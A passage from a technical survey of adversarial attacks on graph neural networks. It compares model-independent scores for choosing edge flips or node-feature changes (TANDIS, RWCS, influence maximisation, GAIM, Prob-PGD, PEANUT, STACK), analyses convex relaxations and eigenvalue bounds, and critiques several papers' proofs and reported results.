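If node 1 of the path is the target and $k=2$, its neighbourhood is nodes 2 and 3. Adding 1–3 or 1–4 brings node 4 into it and scores 1/3. The score doesn't reflect that adding 1–3 also moves node 3 from two steps away to one, because all nodes within range count equally. Deleting 1–2 empties the neighbourhood and scores 1. A second flip can undo part of this change. If the attacker also adds 1–4, nodes 3 and 4 come within range, and the score falls to 2/3 because node 3 was in the original neighbourhood.

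A greedy search makes the best available flip at each step. The standard guarantee is that it reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score if additions never lower the score and the score is submodular. Submodular means that an addition helps at least as much before the attacker makes further choices as after. Sharma and colleagues show that neighbourhood distortion meets neither condition, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

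They also argue that finding the best set of flips is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Their proof starts from the set cover problem, in which one must pick a fixed number of sets that together contain every item. Each set and item becomes a node, edges join each set to its items, and the target starts isolated. Linking the target to a set brings all of that set's items within two steps. The proof as written has a gap, because an isolated target has an empty neighbourhood, and by the formula any non-empty replacement scores 1, however many items it contains. Counting the target as part of its own neighbourhood closes the gap, because the score then rises with every item reached.

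TANDIS learns its search instead. It first trains a GIN, without labels, to give nearby nodes similar vectors. It replaces δ, which has no gradient, with the target's average distance to its old neighbours minus its average distance to its new ones, both measured between these vectors. The attacker then trains a second network by reinforcement learning to predict how much each flip at the target will eventually contribute to this quantity. For a new target, the attacker runs only the second network, once per flip. That network takes the nodes' features as input, so they influence the search even though δ does not include them.

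When Sharma and colleagues replaced the GIN with a GCN, TANDIS did more damage to victims that mix neighbours' vectors as a GCN does, but less to P-GNN, which represents nodes by their position in the graph. An attacker with some idea of the victim's architecture would therefore do better to use that knowledge when choosing between a GIN and a GCN. On ten targets, a greedy search that optimised the same quantity did about 20% more damage than the learned policy but was far slower.

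The main experiment covered three tasks and five victim models, including GNNGuard, which has a built-in defence against poisoning. The main baseline was GF-Attack, always in its GCN version. Averaged over the experiments, the drop in accuracy was more than 50% larger with TANDIS than with GF-Attack. The margin was smaller in node classification. Across budgets of 1, 5, 10 and 20 flips on Cora and Citeseer, TANDIS lowered accuracy more in 27 of 40 comparisons and GF-Attack in 11, with two ties. With a single flip on Cora, TANDIS lowered a GCN's accuracy by 19.2% of its original value, compared with 5.0% for GF-Attack. With 20 flips, the figures were 58.1% and 53.6%. On Citeseer with 20 flips, GF-Attack lowered the GCN's accuracy more, by 67.5% compared with 61.2% for TANDIS.

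These results also re-test GF-Attack, and they agree poorly with the original ones. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, a single flip cost the GCN 9.5% of its original accuracy on Cora, 10.7% on Citeseer and 9.9% on Pubmed. Sharma and colleagues measured 5.0%, 4.9% and 36.9%. Both groups trained on a tenth of the nodes, but Sharma and colleagues balanced the classes in their test set and, on Pubmed, attacked only a sample of it. These differences might explain why their drops on Cora and Citeseer were about half as large, but it is harder to explain why their drop on Pubmed was nearly four times as large. A lead of a few points in any one of these tables is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

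Sharma and colleagues also looked for simple traits of effective flips. Edges to low-degree nodes distorted the neighbourhood more, in line with Kenlay and colleagues' bounds, but the correlation with degree was only −0.15. The strongest correlation was 0.25, for edges to nodes whose neighbours are densely linked to each other.

### Which nodes to alter when the edges are fixed

Someone who controls a few accounts on a social network may be able to change their profiles but not other people's friendships. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, studied this kind of attacker, who can alter the features of a limited number of nodes but not those of high-degree nodes, which represent celebrity accounts. The attacker adds the same small vector $\varepsilon$ to the features of every chosen node, and so only has to choose the nodes.

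In the linear model $Z=M^LXW$, with $M$ the random-walk matrix $D^{-1}A$ and $L$ layers, altering a set of nodes $R$ changes the output of node $j$ by

$$Z_j'-Z_j=\Big(\sum_{i\in R}[M^L]_{ji}\Big)\,\varepsilon W$$

The sum in brackets is the probability that a random walk from $j$ is at an altered node after $L$ steps. It depends only on the graph, and the remaining factor is the same for all nodes. The first strategy of Ma, Ding and Mei, the random-walk column sum (RWCS), adds up this probability over all starting nodes $j$ for each candidate $i$ and picks the candidates with the highest totals. On the path with $L=1$, the middle nodes score 1.17 and the end nodes 0.83. For large $L$ on a connected graph, the score becomes proportional to degree, so RWCS ranks nodes the same way as counting their neighbours.

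For a real GCN, they prove that this total is proportional to the expected first-order rise in the victim's loss. The proof assumes that every node's label comes from the same distribution and that the model's chance of confusing one class with another is the same at every node. It also uses a simplification of the GCN's non-linear functions from earlier work.

As predicted, the loss of a GCN on Citeseer rose almost in proportion to the strength of the perturbation. The number of errors soon stopped rising, however, because an attack can keep increasing the loss by making wrong predictions more wrong. The nodes with the highest column sums also tend to influence the same part of the graph, so the attacker uses its budget on nodes that are already misclassified.

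GC-RWCS is a greedy correction. For each node $j$, it keeps only the 30 nodes with the most influence on $j$ and counts them equally. It then picks the candidate that influences the most nodes, removes those nodes from the count, excludes the candidate's neighbours from selection, and repeats.

Ma, Ding and Mei justify the greedy approach by showing that the misclassification rate is approximately submodular under three assumptions. First, altering more nodes never corrects an error. Second, a set of altered nodes that causes one error also causes others, which is plausible where neighbours resemble each other. Third, of the errors that a set of altered nodes causes, a share greater than $r/(r+1)$ could have been caused by altering just one node in the set, where $r$ is the number of nodes the attacker may alter. If $r$ is 27, or 1% of Cora's papers, that share must exceed 96%. Because this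 third assumption is far more demanding than the others, the theorem is better seen as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

In the experiments, the attacker changed 1% of the nodes and could not alter the 10% with the highest degree. The accuracies are for Cora, averaged over 40 random splits. JK-Net is a seven-layer model that combines the outputs of all its layers.

| Nodes chosen by | GCN | JK-Net |
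|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Random choice | 81.3 | 68.8 |
| Highest permitted degree | 78.2 | 60.7 |
| RWCS | 79.5 | 71.2 |
| GC-RWCS | 78.5 | 52.7 |

RWCS, the score the theorem supports, did worse than random choice against JK-Net. The corrected version did very well there, but against the GCN it did no better than choosing nodes by degree. The improvement came from avoiding overlap between the chosen nodes, which the original score did not account for.

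### Attack as influence maximisation

Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, built the limit on overlap into the score itself. Influence maximisation is the problem of choosing a few people to persuade so that an idea spreads as widely as possible through a network. In one common model each person has a threshold and adopts the idea once the influence of those around them exceeds it. The attack has the same form if a misclassified node counts as persuaded. Node $j$ goes wrong when

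$$\sum_{i\in R}[M^L]_{ji}>\theta_j$$

The threshold $\theta_j$ is the correct class's lead over the wrong class that the attack favours, divided by how strongly $\varepsilon$ shifts the prediction from the correct class to the wrong one. The threshold is therefore higher when the prediction is more confident and lower when the perturbation is more effective.

The attacker cannot compute $\theta_j$ without the model, and the problem is NP-hard even when the thresholds are known. Ma, Deng and Mei treat the thresholds as random. If $F_j$ gives the probability that $\theta_j$ lies below a given value, the expected number of errors is essentially the sum over all nodes of $F_j$ at the influence node $j$ receives. Each altered node adds a fixed amount of influence, so if $F_j$ is concave above zero, each addition raises the expected number of errors by less than it would have earlier. The expected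 number of errors is then submodular, and the greedy guarantee applies. The thresholds need not be independent, because expected values add even when the variables are dependent.

This requirement is much weaker than the 96% above, and it can be checked. Ma, Deng and Mei trained 1,000 GCNs on Cora from different starting points and plotted the thresholds of randomly selected nodes. In most cases, larger positive thresholds were rarer, as concavity requires. But the guarantee covers only the expected number of errors under the assumed distribution. The number in a given network could be quite different, especially since neighbouring nodes tend to fail together.

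The simplest choice is a uniform distribution of thresholds up to $a$. Maximising the expected number of errors then means maximising the total influence, with each node's contribution capped at $a$. Without the cap, this is RWCS. On the path with $L=1$, suppose the attacker has already chosen node 2. Without the cap, node 3 is the best addition because it adds 1.17, compared with 0.83 for node 4. With a cap of 1/3, nodes 1, 2 and 3 are already at the limit, so adding either node 3 or node 4 increases the total by 1/3, all from the influence on node 4, and adding node 1 has no effect.

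The tests compared two versions, one with uniform thresholds and one with normally distributed thresholds, with the earlier strategies. They covered 18 set-ups, combining three datasets, three victim models and two limits on degree. At least one version beat GC-RWCS in 17 set-ups, in most by less than three percentage points. The largest gain was against a graph attention network on Pubmed, whose accuracy fell to 63.9%, compared with 69.1% under GC-RWCS. RWCS again did worse than random choice against JK-Net on Cora, where accuracy was 75.0% under RWCS and 70.5% under random choice.

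Both papers choose nodes without consulting a model, but they use model gradients to construct the perturbation $\varepsilon$. An attacker is supposed to construct it from knowledge of the subject, such as that age is a good predictor of income. The features in these benchmarks have no known meaning, so Ma, Ding and Mei used a model's average gradients to find the most important 2% of features and the direction in which to change them. Ma, Deng and Mei took the gradients from 20 GCNs trained separately from the victim models, which requires labels. The accuracies are therefore for an attacker who chooses nodes using only the graph but uses more information to alter their features.

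### What later attacks mean by model-independent

Some recent attacks do without one kind of access but need another. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) adds new nodes to the graph and needs no surrogate model, but it queries the victim. *PEANUT* (2026) also queries the victim, though only once, to obtain the node vectors of the clean graph. *Blackknife* makes no queries but needs the labels of a batch of target nodes to train its surrogate. Its changes are harder to spot because it rewires edges so that each target keeps its total degree and its number of edges of each type. GF-Attack, SPAC and TANDIS don't have this restriction.

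The table compares the scores that do without both queries and a stand-in for the victim, at least when choosing what to alter.

| Score | What the attacker alters | Knowledge needed | Do features enter? | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter change | Any edges | Edges | No | Projected gradient method; STACK greedily maximises an eigenvalue bound instead |
| Low-rank error (GF-Attack) | Edges at one target | Edges, features, model family | In the formula, perhaps not in the ranking | Scores each flip once and takes the highest |
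| Spectral distance (SPAC) | Any edges | Edges | No | Projected gradient method on fractional flips, then a random draw |
| Neighbourhood distortion (TANDIS) | Edges at one target | Edges, features | Only in the search | Learned policy |
| Random-walk column sum (RWCS, GC-RWCS) | Features of a few nodes | Edges, and which features matter | Only in the perturbation | Highest scores; greedy in GC-RWCS |
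| Expected errors under random thresholds | Features of a few nodes | Edges, and which features matter | Only in the perturbation | Greedy, with a guarantee if the thresholds' distributions are concave above zero |

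## What is gained by letting edges be fractions, and is the problem then convex?

A score ranks alterations, but the attacker still has to find the best one within the budget. Trying them all is infeasible. One experiment below allows 1,000 flips on Cora, and the number of ways to choose them has almost 4,000 digits.

The attacker also cannot score each flip once and choose the highest-scoring ones, because flips interact. On the four-node path, with $k=1$ and the GCN's filter, the two highest-scoring single flips are deleting 1–2 and deleting 3–4, which together change the filter by 1.130. Deleting 1–2 and 2–3 changes it by 1.138, although deleting 2–3 alone scores well below deleting 3–4. A greedy search that rescores the graph after each flip finds this second pair, but similar success isn't guaranteed on a larger graph.

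### From flips to fractions

A continuous relaxation lets each flip take any value from 0 to 1. If $s_{ij}$ is the fraction of the flip for nodes $i$ and $j$, the altered graph is

$$A'_{ij}=A_{ij}+(1-2A_{ij})\,s_{ij},\qquad 0\le s_{ij}\le 1,\qquad \sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\le\delta$$

When $s_{ij}=0.3$, the weight of an existing edge falls to 0.7 and that of an absent edge rises to 0.3. A node's degree becomes the sum of its edge weights, and the formula for the filter still applies.

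Letting edges be fractions gives the attacker a gradient. One calculation gives the rate at which the score changes as the flip at each pair of nodes grows. Without the gradient, the attacker would have to flip each pair separately and recompute the score each time. However, every pair needs its own fraction, whether or not it has an edge. Cora needs 3.7 million of them, and on much larger graphs the attacker has to work on one block of pairs at a time to fit in memory.

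### Step, projection and rounding

K. Xu, Chen, Liu and colleagues (a different Xu from the one behind STACK) applied the projected gradient method to this problem in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019). They used a model's loss as the score, but the method works with any score that has a gradient. SPAC uses this method, as did the test of the filter change on Cora-ML.

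Each round starts with a step uphill. The attacker adds a multiple of the gradient to the current fractions, which usually pushes some of them outside the range from 0 to 1 and the total over budget. The projection then moves to the nearest point that satisfies both limits. If $y$ is the list of numbers after the step, the projected fractions are

$$s_i=\min\{1,\ \max\{0,\ y_i-\mu\}\}$$

The shift $\mu$ is the same for every pair. It is 0 if clipping the numbers to between 0 and 1 already brings the total within budget. Otherwise, it is the value that makes the total exactly δ. The attacker can find this value by bisection, because the total falls as $\mu$ rises.

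Suppose four pairs have values 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 after a step, and the budget is 1. The right shift is 0.367. Subtracting it from each value and replacing the one negative result with zero leaves 0.533, 0.433, 0.033 and 0. Dividing all four values by 2.2 would also bring the total to 1, but it would move the point by 0.69 instead of 0.64 and keep all four pairs above zero, whereas the shift removes the weakest.

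After the last round, the attacker must turn the fractions back into whole flips. The simplest way is to flip the δ pairs with the largest fractions. Another is random rounding, where the attacker makes each flip with probability equal to its fraction. With the four fractions above, about a quarter of the draws flip nothing, half make exactly one flip, and a quarter make two or more and so exceed the budget. The attacker therefore draws many times and keeps the highest-scoring draw that is within the budget.

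### Testing the word "convex"

The set of allowed fractions is convex, since a mixture of two plans that respect the budget also respects it. This makes the nearest allowed point unique and the projection quick to compute, but it doesn't make the search reliable. If the score being maximised is also concave, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its plot never runs above the plot, then every local maximum is the highest point overall. Without concavity, the search can stop at a lower local maximum.

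The filter change is neither concave nor convex, as an example with two nodes proves. If the nodes share an edge and the attacker deletes a fraction $s$ of it, the filter changes by $s/(2-s)$, which is convex in $s$. If they share no edge and the attacker adds a fraction $s$ of one, the filter changes by $2s/(1+s)$, which is concave. A whole flip changes the filter by 1 in both cases, but half a deletion changes it by only a third and half an addition by two thirds.

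On the four-node path this difference reverses the ranking of the flips:

| Flip | Filter change for a tenth of the flip | For half | For the whole flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 1–2 | 0.046 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Delete 2–3 | 0.039 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Add 1–4 | 0.078 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Add 1–3 | 0.064 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

A gradient method that starts with tiny fractions works from the first column of numbers, where both additions have higher values than both deletions. With a budget of one flip and small steps, it moves towards adding 1–4 and stops there, at a change of 0.55, although deleting 1–2 would give 0.79. The result depends on the starting point because, for this budget, each of the path's six flips is a local maximum of the relaxed problem. Once the method has reached one of them, trading a small part of that flip for a small part of any other lowers the filter change.

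This gives a concrete reason why the projected gradient method performed weakly in Xu and colleagues' test, a result they attributed to fractional edges. The distortion is greatest at low-degree nodes, and the flips with the largest filter change tend to involve those nodes. The distortion shrinks as degrees grow, and removing half of an edge between two nodes of degree 100 produces almost exactly half the change of removing the whole edge.

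Some scores are convex in the flips. For example, with the raw adjacency matrix and $k=1$, the filter change is $\sqrt{2\sum s_{ij}^2}$. A convex function cannot be higher in the middle of a segment than at both of its ends, so its maximum over the allowed fractions lies at a corner. When δ is a whole number, the corners are exactly the plans that use only whole flips. The best fractional plan is therefore no better than the best whole one. Random rounding gives an average score, over all draws, at least as high as the score of the original fractions.

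But for the same reason, the relaxed problem is as hard as the original. A method that reliably solved it would also solve the search over whole flips. Maximising a convex function under constraints like these is NP-hard in general, and a hill-climbing method will stop at any corner that is a local maximum, even if another corner is higher.

### Two relaxations that can be solved

Relaxation does make the problem tractable when the goal is to strengthen a network by adding edges. The usual measure of strength is algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian $L=D-A$. It is 0 when the graph is in separate pieces and rises as the graph becomes harder to split. For the four-node path it is 0.59. Adding edge 1–3 raises it to 1, and adding edge 1–4 instead raises it to 2.

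Finding the best set of whole edges to add is NP-hard. In 2006, Ghosh and Boyd, in *Growing Well-connected Graphs*, used the relaxed version, which they could write as a semidefinite program. This is an optimisation problem with a linear objective in which some matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. If $x_e$ is the fraction of candidate edge $e$ and $L(x)$ the resulting Laplacian, the program is

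$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & t\\ \text{subject to}\quad & L(x)-t\left(I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}\right)\ \text{has no negative eigenvalues},\\ & 0\le x_e\le1,\quad \textstyle\sum_e x_e\le\delta\end{aligned}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones and $n$ the number of nodes. The largest possible $t$ is the algebraic connectivity.

This problem is fully convex. Algebraic connectivity is the smallest value of $v^{\top}Lv$ over all unit vectors $v$ whose entries sum to zero. For each fixed $v$, this is linear in the edge weights, and the minimum of linear functions is concave, so a solver can find the true maximum over fractions. Since whole edges are a special case of fractions, this maximum is an upper bound on what whole edges can achieve. For the path with one edge to add, the bound is 2, which proves that no choice beats closing the ring.

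Ghosh and Boyd say that the bound takes little computation for problems of modest size, and they also use the fractions to choose edges. Their companion paper, *Upper Bounds on Algebraic Connectivity via Convex Optimization* (2006), applies the same idea to whole families of graphs. When a family has enough symmetry, they can solve the relaxed problem by hand.

The guarantee depends on whether the goal is to maximise or minimise. An attacker who deletes edges to break a network apart wants to minimise algebraic connectivity. This function is concave, so minimising it is again the hard case, with the best answers at the corners of the feasible set. The relaxation therefore helps someone reinforcing the network much more than someone attacking it.

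Attackers can also get a tractable problem by using a linear model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GAIM*, alter the features of a few nodes and leave the edges alone. They call their setting strict black-box, but the attacker trains a surrogate model, a GCN without its non-linear functions. Suppose the aim is to switch node $j$ from class $\hat c$ to class $c$ by changing the features of a nearby node $i$. In the surrogate, the lead of $c$ over $\hat c$ at node $j$ changes by

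$$\alpha_{ij}\sum_d\,(w_{dc}-w_{d\hat c})\,\varepsilon_d$$

Here $\varepsilon_d$ is the change to feature $d$, the $w$ are learned weights, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ in a power of the graph filter.

This expression is linear, so each feature contributes to it independently. With limits on each feature's value, finding the best changes is a linear program. The solution moves each feature to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. The attacker may change only a fixed number of features, and keeps the changes that contribute most. If the features are yes-or-no values relaxed to the range from 0 to 1, the solution already consists of 0s and 1s, so it needs no rounding.

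The exact solution covers only one pair of nodes at a time. Yang and colleagues still need rules of thumb to combine the best changes for different neighbours into one alteration per node, and to pick the nodes. Even so, when GAIM altered 2% of the features of 1% of the nodes, excluding the 10% with the highest degree, a GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 86.3% to 67.6%. The most effective of eight other ways of choosing nodes lowered it only to 80.0%. On Pubmed the corresponding accuracies were 61.1% and 74.3%. Against a graph attention network on Cora, GAIM was less effective than the influence-maximisation attack with uniform thresholds, leaving accuracy at 61.2% rather than 52.7%.

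The other attacks applied one shared perturbation to every chosen node. When GAIM had to do the same, the GCN's accuracy on Cora was 77.7%, so roughly half of GAIM's effect on that dataset came from tailoring the perturbation to each node, the part of the attack that relies on the surrogate.

### Weighting the filter change by the features

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, stay with edge flips and the projected gradient method but change the score. They ask how much the output of a filter changes on average over the inputs it is likely to receive. Let $E$ be the difference between the filters before and after the attack, and $x$ a column of node values. The output changes by $Ex$, and its squared length is a sum of terms $x_ix_j$, each multiplied by an entry of $E^{\top}E$. Averaging over inputs replaces $x_ix_j$ by its mean,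 $K_{ij}$:

$$\mathbb E\,\|Ex\|^2=\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}\,(E^{\top}E)_{ij}$$

The matrix $K$ records which nodes tend to have similar values. The new score does not require the earlier assumption that these values are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. When that assumption holds, $K$ is the identity matrix and the score is the squared filter change.

It also guarantees that at most half of the inputs produce a squared change of twice the average or more. An attacker would rather have a limit on how often the change falls far short of the average.

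In the experiments with real features, Zhang and colleagues compute $K$ from those features. The score then equals $\|EX\|_F^2$, the squared change in the filter's output for the actual feature matrix $X$, rather than an average over unknown inputs. The attacker needs no labels, queries or surrogate model, but must have the features and choose a filter to attack.

With the raw adjacency matrix as the filter, the formula shows which flips work well together. The effects of two flips with no node in common add up. If the flips join node $u$ to nodes $v$ and $v'$, an extra term $2K_{vv'}$ is added when both are additions or both are deletions, and subtracted when they are one of each. Suppose every node has $K_{uu}=1$, with $K_{uv}=0.5$ for nodes in the same community and −0.5 otherwise. Two flips with no node in common score 4. Adding edges from $u$ to two nodes in the same community scores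 5, because the two new contributions to $u$ reinforce each other. Adding edges from $u$ to two nodes in different communities scores 3, because the contributions partly cancel.

Deleting an edge from $u$ to its own community while adding one to the other community also scores 5. DICE follows this rule, and Zhang and colleagues present their formula as a justification for it.

Their advice for the Laplacian is less secure. They conclude that flips at the same node should be all additions or all deletions, because the mean squared difference between two nodes' values obeys the triangle inequality, but squared differences don't obey it in general. If $u$ has the value 0 and its two partners have −1 and 1, the squared difference between the partners is 4, while those between $u$ and each partner sum to only 2. Adding one edge and deleting the other then scores 6, while adding both scores 2.

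For a model with $l$ layers, Zhang and colleagues give an upper bound: a constant that depends on the model, times

$$(l-1)\,\|E\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(K)+\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}(E^{\top}E)_{ij}$$

where $\|E\|$ is the operator norm and $\mathrm{tr}(K)$ the sum of the diagonal entries of $K$. As printed, this bound is too tight. Take four nodes that all share edges with one another, delete two edges that have no node in common, and let two layers add up the neighbours' values, starting from 1 everywhere. Each node's output falls from 9 to 4. The squared change is 100, but the bound allows only 72.

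The proof assumes that the squared length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the squared lengths, which is false when the changes from different layers point in the same direction. Multiplying the bound by $l$ corrects it without changing the ranking of flips. A more practical limitation is that the attack maximises only the second term, while the first grows with depth. In tests on five-layer GCNs with random weights, its lead over other attacks did shrink in the later layers.

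The search, called Prob-PGD, follows the steps above and finally flips the pairs with the largest fractions. As printed, it starts with every fraction at zero, where the altered graph equals the original. The score is then at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the first step leaves the fractions unchanged. A working version has to start from a different point. The same problem arises with the squared filter change and any other smooth score that measures a distance from the clean graph.

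Zhang and colleagues also caution that gradient methods suit convex objectives and that theirs may not be convex. An attacker who maximises would instead benefit from concavity. With the raw adjacency matrix or the Laplacian, $E$ is linear in the flips, so the score is convex and reaches its maximum at a corner.

The attacks target trained models, without retraining them. The comparison methods are random flips and Wst-PGD, which uses the same search to maximise the worst-case change in the output. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over ten trained models. MUTAG contains molecular graphs and Enzymes contains protein graphs, and the task in both is to classify whole graphs. The GIN is a simplified version of the standard model.

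| | No attack | Random flips | Wst-PGD | Prob-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, MUTAG | 70.0 | 73.2 | 69.2 | 42.9 |
| GIN, MUTAG | 82.9 | 70.5 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| GCN, Enzymes | 56.3 | 49.6 | 52.6 | 44.3 |
| GIN, Enzymes | 56.8 | 45.8 | 39.8 | 36.8 |
| GCN, Cora | 80.1 | 78.3 | 78.5 | 77.9 |
| GIN, Cora | 74.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 56.7 |

Prob-PGD changed the output the most in every case and reduced accuracy the most in all but one. The exception was the GIN on MUTAG, where random flips reduced accuracy more although they changed the output less than a third as much.

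The results on Cora are the most informative about the relaxation. The attacker made 1,000 flips, equal to 18% of the network's links. The attack lowered the accuracy of the GIN, whose filter is the raw adjacency matrix, by 18 points, compared with 3 for random flips. It lowered the GCN's accuracy by 2.2 points, compared with 1.8 for random flips. The GCN divides by degree, so the gap between the models is consistent with the distortion that fractional edges cause in a normalised filter. It could also mean that dividing by degree makes a model harder to disturb.

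The large effect on MUTAG needs more caution. The main text puts the budget at 5% of the edges, but the appendix puts it at 5% of all possible changes. A typical MUTAG molecule has 18 atoms and about 20 bonds, so the second definition would allow between 8 and 16 flips, enough to rebuild much of the molecule. The test set also has only about 38 graphs.

### An exact answer under a different budget

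Capping the sum of the squared fractions, instead of the sum of the fractions, can make the problem solvable even when the objective is not concave. *PEANUT* uses such a budget. Its attacker adds new nodes with zero features, links them to existing nodes by weighted edges and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Let $B$ be the matrix of new weights, with a row for each existing node and a column for each new one.

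In a two-layer GCN without non-linear functions, information can now also travel from an existing node to a new one and back. If the new weights go directly into the normalised filter, the outputs of the existing nodes therefore change by $BB^{\top}H$, where $H=XW$ holds the hidden features (the node features multiplied by the learned weights, before any mixing). The attacker's problem is

$$\text{maximise}\ \|BB^{\top}H\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|B\|_F^2\le\Delta^2$$

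and its solution is

$$B=\Delta\,u\,v^{\top}$$

where $u$ is the eigenvector of $HH^{\top}$ with the largest eigenvalue, scaled to length 1, and $v$ is any vector of length 1.

The eigenvalues of $BB^{\top}$ are never negative and add up to at most $\Delta^2$. The objective depends on their squares, so the attacker does best by putting the whole amount into one eigenvalue and pointing its eigenvector in the direction in which $H$ is largest. The budget depends only on the total size of $B$, so turning $B$ towards any direction uses no more of it. Limiting each fraction to between 0 and 1 would prevent the attacker from turning $B$ freely.

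Small weights also use very little of the new budget. On Cora, with 27 new nodes, the allowance $\Delta^2$ is about 132, enough for 132 whole edges. If $u$ is spread evenly over the existing nodes, the solution links every new node to every existing one, which gives about 73,000 edges of weight 0.04. The squares of these weights add up to 132, but the weights themselves add up to about 3,100. Xu and colleagues cap the sum of the fractions, and this plan would exceed that limit more than twentyfold.

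The attacker cannot compute $u$, because the hidden features depend on the learned weights. *PEANUT* replaces these features with the model's outputs $Z=S^2H$, which the attacker obtains with a single query. For node classification, the paper calls this strictly black-box, but Xu and colleagues' definition allows no queries.

To justify the substitution, the paper derives an upper bound on $\|BB^{\top}Z\|_F^2$ and then equates part of that bound, $\Delta^4\|H\|_F^2$, with the true objective. That term is in general only an upper bound on the objective, and it does not depend on how the attacker distributes the weights. Raising $\|BB^{\top}Z\|_F^2$ therefore need not raise $\|BB^{\top}H\|_F^2$, so the argument fails.

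The substitution is still plausible when linked nodes have similar hidden features, because mixing then changes the dominant pattern little. It works badly when mixing removes the dominant pattern. On the four-node path, suppose the hidden features consist mainly of the pattern with eigenvalue 0.17, plus a tenth as much of the pattern with eigenvalue 1. Two rounds of mixing shrink the dominant pattern to 0.028 of its size and leave the other unchanged. The attacker, who sees only the outputs, therefore aims mostly at the originally weaker pattern and achieves about 13% of the best possible squared change.

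On the three citation networks, attacks based on the model's outputs changed its predictions about as much as attacks based on the true hidden features, and slightly more on Pubmed. The Pubmed result would be impossible if the theorem applied exactly. In practice, the attacker usually adds weights to the adjacency matrix before the model normalises it, and sets negative weights to zero because a simple check would reveal them. Either the normalisation or the zeroing is enough to invalidate the proof of optimality.

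A harder test is whether the eigenvector matters at all. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the linear two-layer model lost on Cora, starting from 86.9% on the clean graph. The last row gives the best of four earlier injection attacks, most of which use optimisation or reinforcement learning to choose their changes.

| Weights of the new edges | 27 new nodes | 135 new nodes | 270 new nodes |
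|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector | 0.7 | 41.6 | 58.7 |
| Random | 0.9 | 33.3 | 56.4 |
| By degree | 0.4 | 10.6 | 55.5 |
| Best earlier attack | 2.2 | 28.3 | 37.9 |

Random weights beat the best earlier attack at the two larger budgets. Most of the damage therefore comes from being allowed to add weighted edges to so many nodes, and the eigenvector adds at most 8 points. With 27 new nodes, the eigenvector did slightly worse than random weights. The same happened on Pubmed at the matching budget of 197 new nodes, where the model lost 6.3 points with the eigenvector and 7.9 with random weights. When the attacker could write directly into the normalised filter, as the theorem assumes, the model lost 59 points with only two new nodes.

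The damage also depends on how a model combines the features of a node's neighbours. With 135 new nodes on Cora, GraphSAGE, a GNN that normally averages over neighbours, lost 3 points, but it lost 49 when it summed them instead. The same was true of GIN, which lost 5 points when it averaged and 52 when it summed. Averaging divides by the total weight of the edges, so many faint edges have little effect beside a few real ones. But this protection depended on the new nodes having zero features. When the attacker gave them random positive features, GraphSAGE lost 55 points.

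An operator who accepts only whole edges would block the attack when it uses fractional ones. *PEANUT* includes a version that rounds by keeping the largest weights for each new node, and leaves improving it to future work. Traffic forecasting is a fairer setting, because its models take weighted edges between road sensors as input. On the largest of three road networks, at the highest budget, the eigenvector attack raised the mean absolute error from 3.5 to 5.8, but random weights raised it to 8.7 and weights based on degree raised it to 9.7.

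## How does an eigenvalue bound replace the costly score?

STACK keeps every edge flip whole and replaces the filter change, L1, with a simpler quantity that depends only on eigenvalues, whereas the fractional-edge approach keeps the score and relaxes the flips. Xu and colleagues give two reasons for replacing L1. It depends on α, and an attacker who doesn't know the model doesn't know which α to use. They also say it takes too much computation, because evaluating it requires an eigenvalue decomposition, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes. The second reason is weak at $k=1$, the setting they used in their experiments.

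### Eigenvalues that do not depend on α

Suppose a number λ and a non-zero vector $u$ satisfy

$$Au=\lambda Du$$

This equation does not contain α. Now let $w=D^{1-\alpha}u$ and apply the generic filter to it:

$$Sw=D^{-\alpha}A\,D^{-1+\alpha}D^{1-\alpha}u=D^{-\alpha}Au=\lambda D^{1-\alpha}u=\lambda w$$

So λ is an eigenvalue of $S$ for every α. The converse also holds, because self-loops make every degree at least 1, so the powers of $D$ are invertible. All the filters in the family therefore have the same eigenvalues and differ only in their eigenvectors.

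On the four-node path, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) solves the equation with λ = 1, since each row of $A$ adds up to the degree of the corresponding node. The random-walk matrix leaves this vector unchanged. The GCN's filter instead preserves the vector of square roots of the degrees, (1.41, 1.73, 1.73, 1.41).

### From the filter change to the bound

The triangle inequality says that $\|X\|\le\|X-Y\|+\|Y\|$ for any two matrices of the same size. Moving $\|Y\|$ to the other side, and then repeating the step with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged, gives the reverse triangle inequality: the norm of a difference is at least the difference of the norms. For the filter before and after an attack,

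$$\|(S')^k-S^k\|_F\ \ge\ \Big|\,\|(S')^k\|_F-\|S^k\|_F\,\Big|$$

If $S$ is symmetric, the squared Frobenius norm of $S^k$ is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $S^k$, which are $\lambda_i^{2k}$. Substituting this gives the spectral bound:

$$L_2=\left|\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\lambda_i')^{2k}}-\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\lambda_i^{2k}}\right|\ \le\ L_1$$

If both filters receive the same random input, with independent values of mean 0 and variance 1, L1 measures how far apart the two outputs typically are. L2 measures only how much their typical lengths differ, so an attack that changes the output's direction but not its length adds nothing to L2.

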